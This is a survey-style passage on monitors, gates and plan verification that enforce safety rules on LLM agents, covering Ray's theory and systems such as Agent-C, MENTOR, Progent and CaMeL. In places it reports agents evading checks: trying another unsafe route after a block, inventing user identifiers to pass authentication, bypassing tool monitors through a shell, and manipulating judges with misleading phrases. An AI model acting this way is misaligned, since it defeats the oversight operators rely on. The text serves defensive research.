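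Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for access" has a bad prefix, any run containing a 61-second wait, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate can prevent an agent's tool calls, but it can only observe a customer's complaint, the clock or a change made by another program. The gate can therefore stop an agent from issuing a refund too early but can't make the agent answer a customer within an hour.

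Schneider also showed that when several monitors run side by side and each can stop the program, together they enforce all of their policies. Developers can therefore write one small rule for refunds and another for file transfers, and test each separately.

Whoever writes a rule must also carefully work out which real operations its words cover. Schneider warned that a program might have many ways to send messages, some of them well hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. For an agent with a shell, sending includes publishing code to a shared repository, uploading a file, and requesting a web address that contains data. A gate that checks only the email tool can enforce its rule correctly and still let data out through these other routes.

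*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) objects to gates partly because a gate has to interpret each tool's format, and formats vary between products. It argues that the model should use evidence from the whole trace when choosing its next action. This could make a defence easier to move between products, but the protection would again depend on the model.

### Holding actions back

A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. An edit automaton can stop the program, suppress a proposed action, or insert actions into the sequence. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of gates for agents, Ray (2026) credits the idea to Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) and uses payments to show what it adds.

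The edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, even though this rule is not a safety property. When the program proposes a payment, the automaton holds it in a buffer instead of carrying it out. If a confirmation arrives, the automaton releases the payment and the confirmation together; otherwise, the payment never happens.

Buffering works only if the action can wait. An email program can hold a message in an outbox, and a database can collect changes in a transaction and apply them together. Railway likewise delays deletions by 48 hours. But an agent often needs the result of one action to choose the next. For example, if it needs a payment's receipt number to request confirmation, but the payment is buffered until that confirmation arrives, neither the payment nor the confirmation will happen.

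### What a gate can enforce before irreversible actions

Ray considers a gate that can't delay actions. When the agent proposes an action, the gate must immediately allow or block it, and it can't undo an action once it has happened.

Ray requires such a gate to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. Transparency means that the gate never blocks or alters any step of a run that complies with the rule. Without transparency the problem would be trivial, because a gate that blocks everything is always sound.

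Ray's first theorem is that a gate can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties whose good prefixes it can recognise. A good prefix is a beginning in which nothing has gone irreparably wrong. The theorem assumes that at least one acceptable trace exists and that the gate's information is correct.

One half of the proof is a recipe for building the gate:

1. Write a recogniser, a small program that reads actions one at a time and reports whether the trace so far is a good prefix.
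2. When the agent proposes an action, run the recogniser one step ahead.
3. If the longer trace is still good, allow the action and keep the recogniser's new state.
4. Otherwise, block the action and keep the old state, since nothing has happened.

The other half shows that gates can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some trace x breaks the rule without ever reaching a bad prefix, so every beginning of x is also the beginning of an acceptable trace. If the agent proposes the steps of x in order, then at each step it might still be following one of those acceptable traces, and a transparent gate may not interfere with it. The gate must therefore allow every step of x, even though x breaks the rule. Ray shows that this argument also holds for gates that make some of their decisions at random.

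The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is hard to enforce from the first payment. If the gate blocks that payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it, but if the gate allows it, the agent may never confirm it after the money has been sent. Letting the gate substitute another action does not solve this, according to Ray, although it can make a block less disruptive.

Developers can often replace such a rule with a similar one that has bad prefixes. One option is to require the confirmation before the payment. Another, based on Schneider's example of a seller who has taken a customer's money, is to have the gate allow only the matching confirmation after a payment. The agent can still stop without confirming, but it can leave at most one payment unconfirmed. However, until it sends the confirmation, it can't do anything else, including looking up the details the confirmation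 needs, unless the developer adds exceptions.

Whether a gate meets the theorem's second condition, recognising good prefixes, depends on its memory and the information it has. A gate that stores a few names but can't add is unable to enforce a spending cap, and a gate with no list of approved recipients can't enforce a rule that depends on one. Ray places Agent-C, which checks rules about the order of an agent's calls, among the gates the theorem covers.

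### A transfer cap worked through

Ray's running example is an assistant that may not transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a total for each recipient and each day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer of v to recipient k on day w, the gate allows it only if

spent(k, w) + v ≤ cap

With a cap of 100, a day might go like this:

| Proposed transfer | Recipient's total if allowed | Decision | Recipient's total afterwards |
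|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to Ana | 40 | Allow | 40 |
| 40 to Ana | 80 | Allow | 80 |
| 30 to Ana | 110 | Block | 80 |
| 20 to Ana | 100 | Allow | 100 |
| 90 to Ben | 90 | Allow | 90 |

A check on single transfers would have allowed the transfer of 30, which is well below the cap. The blocked transfer does not count towards Ana's total, so the later transfer of 20 goes through.

A daily cap on transfers to each recipient has to use a clock that the agent can't set, or the agent could start a fresh total by giving tomorrow's date. It also has to reject negative amounts, since a "transfer" of −40 would let the agent send another 40. A cap per recipient still lets the agent send 100 each to 50 people, so a developer who worries about the overall loss also needs a cap on the total across all recipients.

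A simpler rule is that the agent may send nothing after the user revokes its access. The gate needs a single flag, which the revocation sets permanently.

### What software can work out about a set of rules

Before installing a set of rules, a developer may want to know whether the rules can ever block anything. A rule with a typo might refer to a state that never occurs, so it gives no protection and produces no errors. Ray asks whether software can detect this, and the answer depends on what the rules can count.

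If the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero, the question is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every set of rules. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray builds a set of rules that blocks something only if a given program eventually halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will halt.

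The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's record is independent of the others. With a cap of 100, all totals over 100 have the same consequences, so the software has to consider only 102 cases: the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and "more than 100". It also has to examine only one imaginary recipient, because if the rule can block a transfer to anyone, it can block a transfer to that one. Ray proves that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly over a very long time.

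This restricted class includes caps, daily quotas, verification before access and the rule on revoked access. It doesn't obviously include the rule that would have saved the patent application, because that rule's counter has to go up when someone copies a document and down when someone deletes a copy. Using separate counters for copies made and copies deleted doesn't avoid the problem, because the rule would then have to compare them, which Ray also excludes. Such a rule may still be possible to analyse, but Ray's positive result doesn't cover it.

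These limits apply to analysing rules in advance. A gate can easily enforce a rule from the undecidable class, because at each step it only has to update its counters and check the result.

### Rules that need judgement

A cap depends on numbers, but the rule "never email private data to an unapproved recipient" depends on whether a text contains private data. No exact test exists for that, so the gate has to rely on a judge, usually a language model, which sometimes makes mistakes.

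Let β be the judge's miss rate, the chance that it allows an unsafe action. If an agent makes H unsafe proposals and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H

If a judge has a 1% miss rate, its chance of missing at least one of 50 unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge would need a miss rate of about 0.1%. If only a tenth of the 50 proposals were unsafe on average, a judge with a 1% miss rate would have a 4.9% chance of missing at least one.

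The judge's misses are rarely fully independent. If it misses the private data in one email, it will probably miss it in a near copy. In the extreme case, where the judge catches either all 50 proposals or none, the chance of a miss is only 1%, but a miss lets all 50 emails go out. An agent that rewords its request after each refusal is more worrying, because it is in effect searching for a version the judge will miss.

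Catching more violations usually means blocking more acceptable actions. Ray had 23 models rate 132 short task descriptions, 35 of which were violations. The descriptions came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. With its threshold set to miss at most 10% of violations, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% and blocked 78% of the acceptable descriptions. When the limit was 5%, the procedure for setting thresholds made every model block everything, partly because the sample contained too few violations to justify a less drastic threshold. The models saw only the descriptions, with no history.

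Seeing the history helps a judge only if it can use it. Another of Ray's tests used 123 pairs in which both versions contained the same tool call. The instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output, which had no authority to give it, in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. A judge with half a billion never distinguished the two versions.

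Judges can also be manipulated. Adding one misleading phrase to the text they read raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Such a phrase can't affect a cap on transfers, because the gate checks only the amount. When a developer can state a rule either way, the exact version is worth using even if it blocks more than necessary. "No email to unapproved addresses after opening the customer database" has no miss rate to multiply, although it blocks more than a rule about private data would.

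### How a block changes the rest of the run

All of these calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed. In practice, the agent reads the refusal and then decides what to do next.

Suppose two agents each sometimes try to email a customer list to an outside address. Without a gate, both send the email and finish, so their logs look identical. With a gate that blocks the email, one agent gives up and the other tries to upload the list to a file-sharing site. A developer with only the ungated logs would predict the same result for both. Ray uses a similar pair of systems to prove that no analysis of ungated runs and judges' scores can determine in general how often a gate will have to intervene.

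Ray also ran an agent with and without a gate on the same 389 tasks containing planted instructions. The agent and the judges were small versions of the open model Qwen2.5.

| Judge in the gate | Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | Attacks that succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 34 | 5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 29 | 22 |

The gate with the smaller judge clearly helped, but in a larger run of the same experiment it blocked 78% of all calls. The gate with the larger judge, which used a more permissive threshold, blocked 12% and prevented barely more attacks than it seemed to cause.

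Some of the cases in the last column, which Ray takes as proof that blocking changes the agent's path, may be due to chance. When Ray repeated the ungated runs on these tasks, the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38, so the agent's behavior varies between runs even without a gate. Repeating each setting several times would separate the effect of blocking from chance.

Other evidence suggests that agents look for ways around a block. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes measurements on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which models found other unsafe paths after a gate blocked the direct one. Models also invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A rule that requires authentication before access doesn't prevent this if the gate records only that the agent called the authentication tool. The gate has to record whether the check succeeded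 and for which customer.

Dhodapkar and Pishori measured the *SafetyDrift* monitor's 94.7% detection rate on recorded traces, so no warning ever reached the agent. The rate measures how well the monitor recognises a run that is heading for a violation. Measuring how many violations it would prevent would require running the agents again with the monitor switched on.

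## Checking each step against sequence rules at run time

A run-time monitor sits between an agent and its tools, so it can stop a dangerous call as well as recognise it. Suppose a shop's support agent must authenticate a customer before reading that customer's account. In a τ-bench task that *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes, a simulated customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. The obvious first step is to look up the order, but the rule forbids this until the agent has confirmed who she is. A monitor would handle the lookup like this:

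1. Read the trace so far, which contains no successful authentication.
2. Add the proposed lookup to a copy of the trace.
3. Test the longer trace against the rules. It fails, because no authentication comes before the lookup.
4. Allow the call, block it or substitute another. Here the monitor might block the lookup or steer the agent towards authenticating Sofia first.

Once Sofia has authenticated, the monitor adds the result to the trace, and the same lookup passes the test.

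A language model can carry out the third step, but not reliably. With DynaGuard, a model that judges calls against a written policy, the agent looked up Sofia's order straight away and disclosed the details. Four recent systems use exact rules instead. They might express the account rule as follows:

| System | The account rule | A call that no rule mentions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | When the agent is about to read an account, if the customer is not authenticated, stop | Runs |
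| Progent | Allow reading account 17 (a rule added after customer 17 authenticates) | Blocked |
| Agent-C | Before any read of account a, an authentication must have returned the owner of a | Runs |
| MENTOR | No read of account a until customer a is authenticated | Runs |

Progent thus works like a permitted list. The other three work like forbidden lists, so a forgotten rule leaves a hole.

### AgentSpec and Progent

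*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a call about to run. The check is a set of conditions, which may refer to earlier steps. If they all hold, the enforcement stops the agent, asks the user, runs a preset action or tells the model to reconsider. The language is easy to read, partly because the difficult logic is in separate functions. A rule can contain the condition "is a destructive command" in one line, but someone has to write the function that decides which commands are destructive.

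In tests on a coding agent given 750 risky instructions, the rules intercepted more than 90% of the unsafe executions. For a simulated household robot, they eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories tested, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Checking a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results therefore show that the language can express useful rules and that the monitor enforces them, but not how well a rule set handles risks its writers did not foresee.

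*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses prompt injection. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments, so a rule may, for example, allow messages only to "alice". Forbidding rules take priority over allowing ones. The rules can't refer to earlier calls, so a language model writes a policy for each task and may rewrite it as results come in.

An attacker might trick that model into granting more access. To guard against this, Progent uses a logic solver to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. The new policy takes effect automatically only if

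A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Otherwise the change is an expansion, and an approver has to accept it. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals.

The account rule fits this design badly. Progent has to block the account before authentication and allow it afterwards, and allowing it is always an expansion that someone has to approve. To approve it properly, they must check that the authentication succeeded, which the monitor was supposed to do.

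With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, Progent lowered the success rate of attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every expansion. This makes the low attack rates more impressive, but it also means that the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to them. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which the model writes before it reads any untrusted text and which alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so asking a person instead might be tolerable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people easily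 get wrong when writing them by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver can prevent that loosening only if the approver sometimes refuses.

### Agent-C and the logic of past and future calls

Agent-C's rules refer to the trace directly. Its main predicates are:

| Predicate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Whenever this call happens, that call has already happened | Authenticate before reading an account |
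| After | Whenever this call happens, that call happens later | Close a file after opening it |
| Forall | Every call to this tool meets a condition | Never delete the root folder |
| Exists | At least one call to this tool meets a condition | Create a particular record at some point |

In logical notation, the account rule looks roughly like this, where t and t′ are positions in the trace:

for every t: if callₜ = read(a), then for some t′ < t: callₜ′ = authenticate and outputₜ′ = owner(a)

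The condition on the output excludes failed authentications and successful ones by somebody else, so Sofia can't open a stranger's order by authenticating as herself. However, the shop's policy accepts an email address as proof of identity, so even if the monitor enforces the policy perfectly, anyone who knows Sofia's address can pass as her.

Agent-C translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, which checks whether the formulas can all be true at once. The proposed call may run only if τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable, where τ is the trace with the call added and Ψ is the set of rules. Satisfiable means that some continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. No continuation can put an authentication before a lookup that is already in the trace, so the solver rejects Sofia's lookup. The call also doesn't run if the solver reaches no answer within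 its two-minute limit.

A gate can't enforce "after" rules by blocking calls, because these rules require the agent to do something later. If the agent tries to finish with a file open, Agent-C can mark the run as ended in error, but it can't make the agent close the file. Its guarantee of full compliance therefore covers only runs that end normally.

A language model writes a call in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a model whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing:

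1. The model writes the tool's name, and then each argument, whose type Agent-C checks.
2. When the last argument is complete, Agent-C looks up the relevant state, such as the order's owner, and queries the solver.
3. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C erases it back to the start of the tool's name and has the model choose again, with a penalty against repeating the violation.
4. After too many failures, Agent-C issues a harmless error call, so that the model's next prompt explains the problem.

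Companies that sell access to their models usually don't expose these probabilities, so Agent-C has to ask those models for a whole new call. The guarantee is the same, but the model generates more text. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, using the probabilities took 359 output tokens per model query and completed 42.1% of tasks, compared with 600 tokens and 36.5% when requesting whole new calls.

The main experiments used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial tasks in each domain. Safe success below means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

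| Agent on ordinary retail tasks | Guard | Runs with no rule broken | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

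The design should produce these perfect scores if the rules match the policy, so the last column is more informative. Agent-C doubled the safe success rate of the weak agent but added only three or four points for the strong ones. Results were less favourable on the airline tasks, where Sonnet 4.5 improved from 42.0% to 43.5% and Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

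Strong models benefited more under attack. On the adversarial retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 achieved the forbidden goal in 29.4% of runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C. The extra checking increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

### MENTOR's game against the environment

Blocking a call gives the agent no guidance on what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DynaGuard wrongly required user confirmation and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. MENTOR determines in advance which calls would help.

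It starts from a company's procedural manual. Language models translate the manual into two kinds of rule, one about the order of events and the other about the values of arguments. Software then turns the ordering rules into a game. The agent moves by choosing a call, and the environment replies by choosing the result. Each position in the game records what the agent still has to do and what it must avoid. For a customer who wants information about an account, the positions would be:

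| Position | Authenticate | Read the account | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not authenticated | Makes progress | Unsafe | Unsafe, since the request is still open |
| Authenticated, account unread | Safe | Makes progress | Unsafe, since the request is still open |
| Account read | Safe | Safe | Makes progress |

When the agent tries to authenticate the customer, the game stays in the first row if the environment returns a failure and moves to the second row if it returns a success.

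A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable. Suppose the manual also forbids reading an account after closing the support ticket. Although closing the ticket first breaks no rule at that moment, it would be unsafe because the agent could no longer fulfil the request without breaking the rule later. The game lets MENTOR detect such calls before the agent gets stuck.

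MENTOR needs the meaning of each tool result to follow the game, but tools often reply in ordinary language. An authentication service might return "The surname matches but the postcode doesn't." A separate language model, the labeler, converts such text into one label from a short list, such as "authenticated" or "failed". It also converts the original request into a structured event, such as a request for information about account 17. Once the labeler has converted the text, the checking is exact.

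MENTOR can deliver its verdict in two ways. The "prompt shield" blocks an unsafe call and returns text that cites the manual and suggests a specific call that would help. The "token shield" changes the model's choices as it writes. It gives a token zero probability, or "masks" it, if the token could lead only to unsafe tool names. If "read_account" is unsafe but "read_faq" is safe, the shield leaves "read_" alone and masks "account". It also raises the probability of tokens that lead to a helpful call:

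new p = 0 for a masked token, p + 0.5 × b for a helpful one, and p for the rest

Here b starts at 1 and increases each time the agent takes a step without making the helpful call. The shield then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose the model would choose "read_account" with probability 0.7, "authenticate" with 0.1 and "read_faq" with 0.2, and treat each name as a single token. The shield changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.2, which rescale to 0%, 75% and 25%. If the agent reads the FAQ anyway and the model's preferences stay the same, the chance of authenticating at the next step is 1.1/1.3, or about 85%.

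Masking doesn't guarantee a safe call, because the shield restricts each argument separately and two acceptable values may form an unacceptable combination. MENTOR therefore checks the completed call again. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a request is open, although in tests on MANTRA, a benchmark the same group developed, it stopped doing so after 25 calls.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards on MANTRA. These are the average success rates of single runs in two of the four domains, one about company operations and the other adapted from τ²-bench's airline tasks:

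| Guard | Qwen3 8B, operations | Qwen3.6 27B, operations | Qwen3 8B, airline | Qwen3.6 27B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 72% | 46% | 63% |
| AgentSpec | 71% | 84% | 51% | 60% |
| Progent | 66% | 75% | 45% | 55% |
| DynaGuard | 34% | 51% | 37% | 39% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 80% | 79% | 75% | 67% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 70% | 74% | 70% | 63% |

MENTOR clearly helped the smaller agent. With the larger one, AgentSpec was slightly ahead in operations and retail, though by margins close to the standard errors. On AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group, the prompt shield raised the share of banking tasks that Qwen3 completed in all five attempts from 37% to 80%. On the airline tasks, the same measure rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both commercial models.

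Progent did poorly where permission depended on earlier results. In operations, an agent may install software only after certain checks, so the same call should change from blocked to allowed during a run. That change occurred only once in all of Progent's operations runs. AgentSpec handled this case correctly, using rules written by MENTOR's translation process. This suggests that AgentSpec's failures to enforce authentication in the Agent-C experiments may have come as much from the particular rules as from AgentSpec's rule language. No direct comparison of Agent-C and MENTOR exists.

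### What the guarantees depend on

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* proves that if a trace complies with the formal rules and Agent-C releases another call, the trace still complies after that call is added. Whether this keeps strangers out of Sofia's account depends on conditions outside the proof.

The rules have to cover every tool that reads an account, because a rule about order lookups doesn't restrict a tool that returns the customer's address. They also have to cover every valid way to authenticate. The shop accepts either an email address or a name and postcode, so a rule that accepts only email would lock out some genuine customers.

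The monitor also needs correct information. If MENTOR's labeler reads a failed authentication as a success, the exact rules will still allow access to the account. Labelling errors can also stop legitimate work. In one MANTRA domain, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 2% to 7% when any of five untuned open models did, which is worse than having no shield. A small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, at 68%. In the retail domain, the choice of labeler made little difference.

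Finally, every action has to pass through the monitor. An agent with a shell and the database password can read the account table without calling any account tool, much as the PocketOS agent reached Railway with a token it had found. A monitor of tool calls also misses what the agent writes to the customer, so the agent can repeat any account details that are already in the prompt. For this reason, Anand and colleagues don't consider MENTOR suitable for conversations with people, and a help desk would need other protection for the agent's replies.

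### Translating a policy into rules

Establishing that a formal rule means what the policy's author intended is harder than testing a labeler or closing off other routes with a sandbox. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats this as the main bottleneck. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a planning language had the right meaning. A monitor with a mistranslated rule may report no violations while enforcing the wrong rule.

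The figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models could translate descriptions of toy planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, into PDDL, a language that lists the facts that hold at the start and those that must hold at the end. An algorithm compared each translation with a correct version, allowing for different ways of stating the same problem. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The higher figure, 34.2%, is the survey's number for the best model with extra training on the task. The range therefore comes from two models on one benchmark, not from several studies.

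It is also a poor estimate of how often models mistranslate safety rules. GPT-4o is an old model, and none of the problems was a safety policy. The problems are also long. More than half of those about blocks contain between 41 and 60 facts, and one error makes the whole translation wrong. A translator that got each of 50 facts right 97% of the time, independently, would get only 22% of the problems entirely right. A single rule about authentication is much shorter, but errors add up across a whole policy in the same way. If each of 45 rules independently had a 97% chance of being right, the set would have about a 25% chance of containing no mistake. The gap *Planetarium* found between valid and correct translations also applies to safety rules, because a developer who checks only that the rules load and run will miss most of the errors.

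Language models have had mixed results writing actual agent rules. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87.3% of risky code in new cases but prevented only five of the eight traffic violations. Its mistakes included a rule that protected only the system files that appeared in the examples, one that banned all pouring, including watering a plant, and one that applied a fog speed limit only in the fast lane. In the Agent-C experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into rules that gave Qwen3-8B the same scores as the hand-written ones, but this was tested on only one policy with one agent.

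To check its translation of the manual into rules, MENTOR has one model write the rules and another write sample traces, labeling each as compliant or not. Software reports any disagreement for the models to resolve. Agreement is some evidence that the rules are right, but both models may misread the manual in the same way. The choice of rule-writing model greatly affected results, with Qwen3 succeeding in all three attempts on 64% of the operations tasks using rules from Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% using rules from a Claude Sonnet model.

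Defenders of formal rules can reply that people can review the translation once and reuse it, so nobody has to take it on trust. Wang and colleagues covered the 750 risky coding cases with 25 rules and 250 household cases with 12, and a single rule about pouring prevented 96 of the household hazards. MENTOR builds one set of rules for each manual and links every rule to the sentence it came from, so a reviewer can compare the two. Spending an hour reviewing a rule that will govern thousands of runs is a better use of a person's attention than approving thousands of calls one by one.

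This is a good reply for a stable policy such as "authenticate before reading an account". It is weaker for Progent, because a person would have to review the new rules it writes for each task. The coverage figures also make small rule sets look more effective than they are. The 750 coding cases are 30 variations on each of 25 known risks, so one would expect about 25 rules to cover them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that new risks will need new rules. Reviewers can make mistakes too. Anand and colleagues cite studies in which even experts misunderstood temporal logic, the notation MENTOR uses for ordering rules. Missing rules may be harder to spot than wrong ones, because reviewers would have to check the list of tools as well as the rules to notice that nobody wrote a rule for the address tool.

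## Verifying a whole plan before the first action

A monitor that checks calls one at a time can allow one step of a task and then block another that the task needs. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to book a new flight and cancel the old one. The booking breaks no rule, so the monitor allows it. It then blocks the cancellation because the customer has already flown the first leg, leaving the customer with two bookings. If the agent had written down all its steps first, software could have checked that every possible path through the plan ended with both changes made or neither. That check would have rejected a plan that booked the new flight before confirming that the old one could be cancelled.

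A written plan also contains the later steps, which Schneider's monitors have no information about. A verifier can therefore check in advance that every path to a successful finish includes a required follow-up, such as reading a file back after writing it, though this helps only if the agent follows the plan.

Planning first also protects an agent against instructions planted in outside data. If the agent chooses its operations before it reads any of that data, nothing in the data can add an operation. CaMeL is built mainly for this protection, while Soteria, a newer system, is built mainly to find missing steps.

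### Plans and programs

In the plan-then-execute pattern described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model turns a request into a fixed list of tool calls. For "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the model plans to read today's calendar and then send an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank. The model may read the calendar to fill in the body, which the action-selector pattern would not allow, but nothing in the calendar can change the list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that software check the plan against fixed security policies before execution, during which the plan stays unchanged.

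A fixed list of actions is too rigid for a request such as "notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation", because the number of emails isn't known when the model writes the plan. In the code-then-execute pattern, the model instead writes a short program, which can contain loops and conditions. The program can also pass untrusted text to other models that can't call tools.

Both patterns prevent an agent from using the results of its actions to decide what to do next. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent that answers questions from a database can still write a query and chart the result, but it can no longer check whether the result answers the question.

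### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a code-then-execute design. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program.
2. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, for example to find an address in an email, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
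3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks these records against security policies. One policy might stop the program from emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs. If the program contains "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder", the due date on the invoice determines whether the reminder goes out. But untrusted data can't add a branch that the privileged model didn't write.

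The privileged model also has to write code that processes tool results it never receives, so it must be given their format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks.

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in AgentDojo, but estimates of how much ordinary work it completes vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59. The rerun connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, so the low score may partly reflect the setup.

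Some of CaMeL's measured safety comes from runs that stopped early. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL was safe but left the user's task unfinished, and 4,706 of these contained at most two tool calls. An agent that fetches a document and then stops will resist most attacks. The test used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, with an unmodified version of CaMeL.

Stronger models seem to be better at planning before they see any tool results. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended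 agent on the median AgentDojo task.

### A cancellation plan that Soteria rejects

CaMeL's policies look at the arguments of each call and where they came from. A program that cancels a reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown could satisfy all of them. Soteria checks this kind of procedure. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, start from two kinds of rule. A tool contract states a tool's precondition and postcondition, and a policy specification is a formula about the whole trace. For an airline that forbids cancellation after any flight has been flown, the formula says roughly:

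for every call c = cancel(r), there is an earlier call c′ = check_no_flown(r) whose result was "true"

A plan consists of states, which are stages of the procedure, and transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call. It may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold before the transition can happen. The plan ends in success or a safe halt.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the planner, a language model, proposes this:

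| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, otherwise not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

For each state s, the verifier builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything that could be true when the plan gets there. Following a transition adds its guard and whatever the tool's postcondition promises. The verifier then has three things to prove:

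- Contracts: whenever a transition with guard g calls a tool with precondition P, Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
- Progress: every state is reachable, and if its exits have guards g₁ to gₙ, then Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so at least one exit is always open.
- Policy: at every end state, the log of calls made along the way satisfies every policy specification.

Soteria sends these conditions to Dafny, a program verifier, which tries to prove that they hold for all possible values. The cancellation plan passes the progress check because the number of hours is always either at most 24 or more than 24.

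The plan fails the policy check. On the path to "not permitted", the log contains no cancellation, so the rule about flown flights holds trivially. On the path to "done", the log contains a cancellation but not the earlier check for flown flights that the formula requires. Before the agent calls any tool, Dafny reports the failure and Soteria sends the planner the rule that the plan broke. A corrected plan would check for flown flights after the lookup and continue only if there were none.

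Long plans are harder to get right, so the planner can build them from sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately, and the larger plan relies only on the sub-plan's contract. In airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within eight retries when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

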